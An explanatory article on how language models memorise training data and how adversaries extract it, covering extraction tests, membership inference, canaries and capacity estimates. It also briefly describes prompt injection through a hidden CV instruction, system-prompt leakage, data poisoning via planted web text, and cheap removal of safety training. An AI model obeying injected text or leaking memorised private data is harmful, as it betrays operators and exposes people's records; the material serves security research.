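# Memorised training data and built-in model weaknesses as security risks in deployed AI

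## What a trained model keeps, and who might exploit it

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set during training on examples. The weights store general patterns, such as the rules of grammar or the look of a stop sign, and sometimes specific details, such as a page of a novel or the phone number on one person's website. Someone with access to the model may be able to recover those details or work out whose records the developer used. The way models compute creates a second risk, because a carefully built input can make a model give a wrong answer or act on a stranger's instructions.

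Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning, and it began with spam. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could learn which words to add to a junk email to get it past another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on training data to 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Many researchers still hoped that more complex models would resist attack, until Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and others showed between 2012 and 2014 that they did not. Research on privacy attacks grew separately out of statistics, where researchers found that published totals could reveal individual records. Reza Shokri and colleagues asked in 2017 whether a model reveals who was in its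 training data, and in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from the language model GPT-2. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. By July 2024 the NIST team had counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning since 2021.

### How a language model produces text

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In some models, the vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Given some text, called the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model only produces these probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the model runs again.

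Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always yields the same output. The simplest check for copying in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) is therefore to generate one output and see whether it matches the training text exactly. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the 40 or so most likely tokens, so the same prompt can yield different outputs. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave an early Llama model from Meta the first half of a famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. Under sampling, the model had a 35% chance of producing the second half word for word. Some of its other outputs were only slightly different.

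That 35% is a generation probability: the probability that a model, given a certain prompt, produces a certain sequence. It is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, which is very high for ordinary prose, the model generates the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. At 100 tokens, the figure is 0.0027%. A long passage with a high generation probability is therefore unusual, and when the passage comes from the training data, the usual explanation is that the model has memorised it.

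Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens, far more than any team could read through for private material. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. To make a chatbot, developers typically fine-tune on model answers that people wrote, then have people compare pairs of outputs, train a second model to predict which one they prefer, and adjust the chatbot towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A hospital or bank may then fine-tune the model again on its own records.

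The effects of the later training stages are fairly easy to undo. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects security, cites several experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training with a little more fine-tuning.

### Data in the weights and data in the system

In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) count a piece of training data as memorised when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Security researchers often need a wider definition, because someone can learn about a record from a model that cannot reproduce it. Under the wider definition, a model has memorised a training example if its weights hold information about that specific example beyond what general patterns explain. Extraction means getting the model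 to output memorised training data exactly or nearly exactly.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. A failed extraction therefore does not show that the passage was absent from the training data. Records in the training data are called members, and records outside it are called non-members. For text, these researchers also count near-duplicates as members, because a changed comma makes no difference to what the model learned from.

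Whether the model actually contains a copy has been disputed, including in court. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could read the day's *Times* off a toothpick by measuring it the right way, and that nobody would sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that training puts the text into the model and prompting only extracts it.

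I find it useful to ask how much text the prompt supplies.

In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to output a nearly perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel from only the first few words of its first chapter. The prompt was too short to supply the rest of the text, so it came from the model's weights. But when a prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, a correct copy is not evidence of memorisation, because Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that the model repeats training text and new text equally well.

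Much of what a chatbot can leak was never in its model's weights. The operator usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. Many systems search a document store for each question and paste the passages they find into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Some also keep a memory of earlier conversations and paste that in. The provider may keep logs of conversations on its servers, and these can leak without any involvement of the model.

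Leaks from the prompt can be crude or subtle. Vassilev and colleagues report that, for certain models, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts in some tests. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an experiment that put a four-digit password into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and then asked only for a list of random integers. The model's choice of integers could still reveal information about the password to an adversary who knew the model's weights and the rough form of the prompt.

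The remedy depends on where the data is held. An operator can remove the password from the system prompt, or a file from the document store, by deleting it there. But deleting a web page after a model has been pretrained on it does not change the model's weights. If a provider later trains on its users' conversations, data from the logs can also enter the weights.

### Intrinsic weaknesses and software faults

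An intrinsic weakness is a weakness of the trained model itself, which would remain even if the software around it had no faults. SQL injection, by contrast, exploits an ordinary software fault. A website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a piece of command language can make the database run it. Programmers can fix this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

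If a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, an applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the resemblance to SQL injection misleads people who know web security. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and CV. Developers can train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, or mark outside text as data, though David C expects such measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

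That expectation is a judgement about how current models work, and nobody has proved that a future design could not keep instructions and data apart. For systems in use now, the advice to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do seems sound. For example, if a system reads email from strangers but has no ability to send money, no email can make it send any.

Models in general are harder to repair than conventional software, where most patches change a few lines of code. Zingg and colleagues find that light repairs, such as further fine-tuning, often fail to remove a vulnerability and sometimes only hide it better, so retraining from scratch is the only sure way to remove it. Retraining is expensive, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the old copies.

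Some problems with a model file are not built into the model itself. For example, some models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, come with loading scripts that contain malicious code. Deleting the script solves that problem without changing the model's weights.

### What an adversary can reach

At the lowest level of access, the adversary can only send prompts and read text replies, as any customer can. That can be enough to look for training data. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), the adversary prompts a model trained on DNA sequences with the start of a sequence and looks for continuations that recur in nearly the same form, since repetition hints at memorisation.

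Some services also return output probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) models a provider that reveals the probabilities of the m most likely tokens at each step, where m ranges from 0, which gives the adversary only text, to the size of the vocabulary, which gives the adversary every token's probability. An adversary can use these probabilities to rank guesses. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), the adversary already has the beginning of a training passage, has the model generate many possible endings, and uses the probabilities to help pick out the true one. Access to text alone and access to text with probabilities are both black-box, meaning the adversary can only query the model.

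An adversary with the full weights (white-box access) can run the model privately, so no provider filters the output or notices a million queries. The adversary can also compute the probability the model assigns to any chosen passage in a single pass. As of October 2026, according to Zingg and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 families were closed, while Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 had open weights. A smaller group, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, also published training data and code.

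The same review finds that having a model's weights helps only slightly with attacks that test whether a record was in the training data. The weights can help a great deal with attacks that make a model misbehave, and inputs built against an open model sometimes work on closed ones too.

An attacker can also influence a model's training, which requires no access to the finished model. An outsider can post text on websites that developers are likely to collect, or buy a lapsed web address that a published dataset still points to. An employee can alter the data or the code, and a dishonest developer controls the whole training process. The applicant with the doctored CV has none of these four kinds of access and only needs to write something that the model will later read.

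### What an adversary wants

Some adversaries want to extract the training text or the contents of the prompt. Others want to learn whose records were in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Still others want to cause errors. For example, researchers have altered stop signs so that image-recognition models misclassified them as speed limit signs.

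Taking control of actions matters most with agents, systems that let a language model use tools such as a browser or an email account, because an injected instruction can then lead to a sent message or a purchase. The remaining aim is to copy the model. This often helps with the other aims, because an adversary who recovers the weights through queries moves from black-box to white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues also list attacks that make a service slow or unavailable, and misuse, in which users try to get around a model's safety training.

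### True and false positives

Many attacks end in a yes-or-no claim, such as "this record was in the training data", and a claim of that kind can be wrong in two ways. Suppose an adversary runs a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these results:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The test correctly flags 300 of the 1,000 members, a true-positive rate of 30%. It wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 1%. Of the 310 records it flags, 97% are members.

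The test's flags are less reliable when members are rare. If it runs on 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members with the same 30% true-positive rate and 1% false-positive rate, it flags 300 members and 1,000 non-members, so only 23% of its flags are correct. The adversary would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with the true-positive rate still at 30%, for three in four flags to be correct.

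## How training leaves specific data in the weights

Pretraining raises the probability of the actual next token in the same way whether that token follows from a rule of grammar or belongs to one person's phone number. Training reduces the loss, which for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) shows how reducing the loss changes the model's scores. Each step pushes the actual token's score up in proportion to 1 − P and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is therefore strong when P is 10% and almost zero when P is 99%.

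Suppose a web page ends with "call us on" and a ten-digit phone number. The model learns from millions of other pages that digits follow this phrase, so it gives each correct digit a probability of about 10%. General patterns can't raise that probability further because the digits are arbitrary. The loss on the whole number is then 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits, and training still pushes up the score of each correct digit with 90% of the maximum strength. Training can reduce the remaining loss only by changing the weights to encode this particular number.

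Most of the changes that a single page makes to the weights fade, because every page uses the same weights and the updates for later pages partly overwrite earlier ones. A pattern common to thousands of pages is reinforced thousands of times, but a phone number found on one page is reinforced only when the model trains on that page again.

A model can store the answers to specific questions without getting better at the task. Zhang and Emami added 50 questions and their answers from each of five benchmarks to the training data of six models, and held back another 950 questions from each benchmark. They also added a term to the loss that rewards extra confidence in the training text. As they gave that term more weight, accuracy on the 50 planted questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the held-back questions barely changed. They stress that models already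 memorise under ordinary training, without the extra term.

### Why rare cases have to be stored

Textbooks long treated memorisation as a failure to generalise, which a careful developer could tune away. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that for many kinds of data the most accurate model has to memorise. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input, and he defines memorisation by comparing two training runs:

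memorisation of example i = P(correct label for i, when i is in the training data) − P(correct label for i, when i is left out)

A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it trained on it.

Feldman assumes that data comes in many distinct kinds, a few common and most rare, and that a model does badly on any kind missing from its training data. For example, a hospital might train a model to diagnose diseases from 10,000 labelled scans, of which 200 look like no other scan in the set. Of these, 100 might show unusual forms of a disease, each found in one in 10,000 patients, and the other 100 might show oddities each found in one in ten million. Memorising the diagnoses for the unusual forms would let the model get another 1% of future scans right, while memorising those for the oddities would add only 0.001%.

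Each of the 200 scans appears only once in the training data, and there is no way to tell from a single scan how often its kind will come up again. To get the 1%, the model has to memorise all of them. The patients with freak scans therefore leave a trace in the weights for almost no medical benefit. The model memorises some wrong labels for the same reason, because when a mislabelled scan is the only one of its kind, there are no similar scans to correct the label.

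Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing to memorise:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. In the hospital example it is about 0.005%, and 200 × 0.005% gives the same 1%. Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

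In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation in real image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the images. They scored how strongly each image was memorised by comparing the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images from the training data lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

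That gap is modest. Their evidence from individual images is more persuasive, because the theory predicts that one stored example should help with rare test cases of the same kind. They found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, on which at least one memorised training image made a significant difference to accuracy by itself. For 1,298 of these, exactly one training image did. In most cases, the training image and the test image looked alike. The models memorised far less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety.

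The theory has less support for language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes the first direct test of it on such tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, treats language experiments as confirmation but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that stored rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

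Feldman's argument about memorised labels explains why developers cannot expect to remove all memorisation without losing accuracy. It does not show that a good model must also be able to reproduce training text verbatim. A model that answers questions about an obscure town needs to store facts about the town, but not the exact wording of the page they came from.

### How much a model can hold

A model can complete "2 + 2 =" without having seen that sum before, so a correct completion is poor evidence that the model has stored the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures compression to separate the information a model holds about particular training examples, called unintended memorisation, from the information it holds about language in general. The better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits a program needs to store that passage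 with the model's help. The number of bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model generates the passage.

Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 40 bits with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. A sum that both models can work out counts as zero because the trained model saves no bits on it. With real text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. They used a larger model trained on much more data, including the text in question. If that model had also memorised a passage, the method would understate how much of it the trained model had memorised.

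Random data avoids the difficulty because it has no general patterns to learn. The team generated sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. They then trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The amount stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single weight). One model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

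The same team mentions a commercial-scale model with 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the sums are:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

Memorisation must be very uneven, with almost nothing stored about most pages and a great deal about a few. If the model's capacity of 3.6 gigabytes were spread evenly over its training data, each 1,000-token page would get about two bits. A single phone number needs 33, so nobody could recover anything from such a model. Yet open models do reproduce long stretches of certain books. Uneven storage makes this possible, since 3.6 gigabytes could hold some 870 million phone numbers if the weights held nothing else.

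The 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so the 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger than the largest of them. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to check a formula that uses capacity to predict the success of membership inference. Their small models were trained on each random sequence hundreds of times or more, whereas a commercial model may be trained on most pages only a few times.

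A more recent estimate is much lower. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also trained models on random data and arrived at 0.785 bits per parameter. Several differences in method push their figure down:

| | Morris and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per model | 100,000 to 20 million | about 5,500 to 21,000 |
| What the model has to store | all 64 tokens of each sequence | one label after four input tokens |
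| Information per example | 704 bits | about 7 bits |

Song and Ye also trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Developers use both to discourage memorisation. In models this small, the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back also take up between a quarter and two-fifths of the parameters. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes. Song and Ye wanted a figure for comparing their own models, and they warn that it is the storage those models achieved, not an upper limit.

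The Morris figure is therefore the better guide to what a language model could hold, though it too is only a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. An earlier estimate by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which Morris and colleagues cite, falls between the two figures at about 2 bits per parameter. The conclusion about unevenness holds whichever figure is used. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the large model would hold less than 0.8 gigabytes, so its storage would have to be even more uneven.

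### Copies, corpus size and timing

Repetition is the obvious candidate for what determines which pages take up a model's limited capacity. Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, and the completions that still succeeded came from predictable text. The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in ordinary web data, however, because much-copied passages also tend to be simple or famous.

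In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repetition by planting text in the training data themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions into the training data of half the models. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any systematic difference between texts inserted 16 times and texts inserted 0 times must come from the copies. Together, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

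More copies of a text in the training data led to more memorisation. For some benchmarks, a single copy raised the accuracy of the models trained on 100 billion tokens. When the training data contained 16 copies of an invented biography, an adversary who knew most of the person's details could get the 8-billion-parameter model to supply a missing one with almost 100% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the adversary knew only the person's name.

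With the same number of copies of a text, models trained on 500 billion tokens also memorised less on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text. The commercial example's corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 30 times as large as their larger one, so a text with 16 copies should be safer there. But a larger web crawl also collects more copies of text that is repeated across the web, and dilution does not protect a text if its number of copies grows as fast as the corpus.

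To test the effect of timing, the team trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained on the same texts throughout. They therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in the training order. This is hard for a developer who does not know which of several trillion tokens are sensitive. The finding also suggests that fine-tuning a finished model on private records, as a hospital might, puts the most sensitive data at the stage when the model is most likely to memorise it.

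Models also forget some of what they learn during training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model. The probability the model gave to a batch of text jumped right after it trained on that batch, but much of the gain then faded. By the end of training, benchmark questions that had appeared 4 times in the training data raised the model's score on them by about one percentage point, while 144 appearances raised it by 19 points. They also planted canaries, which are unique artificial strings used to measure memorisation. Canaries made of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise, and going from one copy to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk.

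A model can memorise text from inexact copies. In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on near-duplicates of certain sequences, and the model completed 74.4% of the originals word for word without having seen the exact text. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. At high repetition, an adversary who knew only a person's name extracted correct details more often from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on identical copies. A developer who removes only exact duplicates would miss both the near-duplicates and the paraphrases.

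Larger models memorise after fewer copies. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model needed fewer copies on every test, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, found about three times as much memorisation in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as in a 70-million-parameter one. Song and Ye's measurements suggest why. In their small models, the time needed to memorise a dataset depended mainly on what fraction of the model's capacity it filled. By their fitted curve, a dataset that fills 10% of capacity takes about 37 passes through the data, and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100. The same dataset fills a smaller fraction of a larger model, so the larger model memorises it sooner. Spare capacity is not the only factor, though, since some of their models had enough capacity to memorise an arithmetic task but learned the general rule first.

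The format of the training text also affects how much a model memorises. Developers of coding models often cut a document into three parts and move the middle part to the end, so that the model learns to fill gaps. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, one in this format and one in normal reading order. The data included book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. The two models did about equally well on ordinary benchmarks. Given 100 tokens of an excerpt, the normal model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 32 tokens exactly in 3,279 of the places tested, compared with 2,230 for the gap-filling model.

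The gap-filling model caught up as the number of copies grew, and at 128 copies it was slightly ahead on passages of this length. Von Arx and Dieudonné's explanation is that gains level off in normal order because every copy presents the same sequence. The gap-filling format cuts each copy in a different place, which spreads the learning over many partial versions of the passage.

### Where memorised text sits

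Evidence is mixed on whether a model stores each memorised passage in its own small set of weights, which a developer could find and delete. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Zhang and colleagues cite some earlier studies that place memorised content in particular feed-forward neurons, some that point to attention in the deeper layers, and some that find it spread across the network. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, they could no longer detect which examples it had memorised, which suggests that most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers.

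Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised data in directions, which are patterns of small changes to many weights at once, rather than in particular places in the model. A direction's curvature describes how sharply the loss rises as the weights move along it. For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a slight change along them stops the model from reproducing the passage. These directions differ between passages, so their curvature averages out to almost nothing over a large sample of text. Directions that are involved in many texts, such as those for grammar, keep a steady curvature in the average. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put the shared ones at the top and those for memorised details near the bottom.

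The sorting worked fairly well on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, though the separation was not clean. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

Merullo and colleagues then removed the flatter directions from the feed-forward parts of three late layers. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which trains on a list of passages to suppress, reduced recall of the quotations only to 60%.

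The edit also damaged other abilities, though very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---:|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recall of memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the original model had memorised its sums or calculated them with a fragile mechanism that happens to use the same directions in the weights as memorised text. They also do not claim that the edit erased the memorised passages. When they shifted the starting point of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced rose from about 7 tokens to 13, and they expect further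 training to bring some of the memorised text back.

The edit mostly reduced recall of rare facts. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by at most a few points, but accuracy on who runs a given company dropped by 78%. Feldman's theory is about labels, not facts, but it would lead us to expect this pattern, because a model's knowledge of rare things depends on a few examples, and an edit that removes the traces of individual examples also removes that knowledge.

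## How to show that a model has memorised something

Merullo and colleagues counted how many passages a model could still recall after their edit by giving it the start of each passage and checking whether it produced the rest exactly. Researchers call this test discoverable extraction. In the standard version, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text and gives the model the first 50 (about 37 words), called the prefix. The model then generates 50 more by greedy decoding, and the passage counts as extracted if all of them match the true ending, called the suffix. Google and Meta have both reported results from this kind of test when releasing models.

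A tester can give the model the first half of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the second half. The tester needs a copy of the training text to do this, so the result measures what the model has memorised more than how well any particular attack would work. If the model completes a high proportion of the passages, someone who has the first half of a passage could often get the second half from it.

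### One try or many

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorised well. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were each the model's top choice, but the next was its second choice. Greedy decoding took the top choice instead and never returned to the passage, so the standard test recorded a failure. When the model sampled from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

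The probabilistic version of the test records the probability that the model would generate the suffix. To calculate this without generating any text, the tester feeds the model all 100 tokens at once, reads off the probability of each suffix token given the true tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities.

If each try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

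P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of success on each try is p = 0.001, 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3,000 tries give a 95% chance. For small p, a 95% chance takes roughly 3 ÷ p tries. The Pythia passage, with p = 16.2%, needs 17 tries. An adversary looking for a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success among thousands of failures may be enough. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in the tokens of a passage over a series of steps instead of from left to right.

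Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while sampling could extract 9.04% with unlimited tries. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

The greedy rate can also overstate the risk from an attacker who makes only a few tries. An attacker using sampling would need about 170 tries per email to extract 1.3% of the emails with near certainty (99.9%). The greedy rate can also rank models wrongly. It was higher for a small Pythia model than for GPT-Neo, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling.

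Given enough tries, a model might produce an email by luck. To measure how often this happens, the team ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam collection that served as unseen text. They counted an email as extractable if the model had at least a 10% chance of producing the suffix within the allowed number of tries. Almost none of the unseen emails were extractable with up to 50,000 tries, and fewer than 1% were even with far more. More than 5% of the Enron emails were extractable.

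### Near misses

The standard test requires an exact match, so even a difference in punctuation counts as a failure. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe a separate test with *The Great Gatsby* in which the greedy output from an early Llama model matched the book except that it ended in an ellipsis instead of a full stop. A near-verbatim test allows a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the original.

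Under sampling, the exact ending had a probability of 14.3%, the version with the ellipsis 14.8%, and a third version, two edits away, 6.7%. An adversary who would accept any of the three has a 36% chance of success per try. The total probability of a near-verbatim ending is higher, but there are too many possible variants to add up, so the team's method searches for likely ones and gives a lower bound.

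In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri count the suffix tokens that are not the model's top choice. With ten-token suffixes, they class about 90% of training sequences as partially memorised, meaning at least one token is not the top choice. Some of these sequences could be extracted by correcting only one or two tokens. But a good model also predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen, so the count alone does not distinguish memorisation from good prediction.

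### Canaries and exposure

A model can give a text a high probability without having memorised it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) points out that any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of unrelated words, even if only the unrelated words were in its training data. A canary avoids this problem because its content is random, so general knowledge of language doesn't help a model guess it.

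In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then computed the probability of the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number and ranked the results. The number they had planted came first out of a billion. Their exposure score expresses the rank on a logarithmic scale:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

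For a nine-digit number, the maximum score is log₂(1,000,000,000), or about 30. A planted number that ranked 1,000th would score about 20. A number that was never planted would typically rank near the middle and score about 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses an adversary needs if they guess in order of probability. The maximum depends on the number of possibilities, so a score of 13 is close to the maximum for a four-digit code but well below it for a nine-digit one.

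The standard completion test can miss a canary that has the maximum exposure. After "The random number is", the model's top choice for the first digit was 0, but the planted number starts with 2, so greedy decoding would have missed it. Exposure can therefore detect weaker traces of memorisation. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses it to detect slight increases in a code's probability when the model's responses show no sign of the code. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements.

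Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google trained the feature's model on the emails of millions of users. The team planted phrases of random words in a training set of over a billion word sequences, inserting each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10, which made the phrase roughly 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative. It was still far too unlikely for the team to extract with their methods.

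Because the tester chooses the canary at random, a high exposure score is very strong evidence that the model memorised the string. But someone has to plant the canary before training, which most outside researchers cannot do. The score measures how readily a model memorises strings of that type and cannot show whether the model memorised a particular customer's email.

### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

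For real text that is already in the training data, the tester needs another way to find out what the model could have predicted anyway. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison:

1. Collect texts that are known non-members but resemble the candidates in source, format and length. These are the controls. For Wikipedia, they can be entries written after the model's training data ends.
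2. Score every control, for example by its generation probability.
3. Set a threshold that very few controls exceed. With 5,000 controls and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
4. Score the candidates in exactly the same way, and claim memorisation only for those above the threshold.

If a candidate was not in the training data and was chosen in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. The false-positive rate, which is the chance that such a candidate beats the fifth-highest control, is therefore at most 5 in 5,001. The likelihood-ratio tests common in membership inference instead compare one text's scores across many models.

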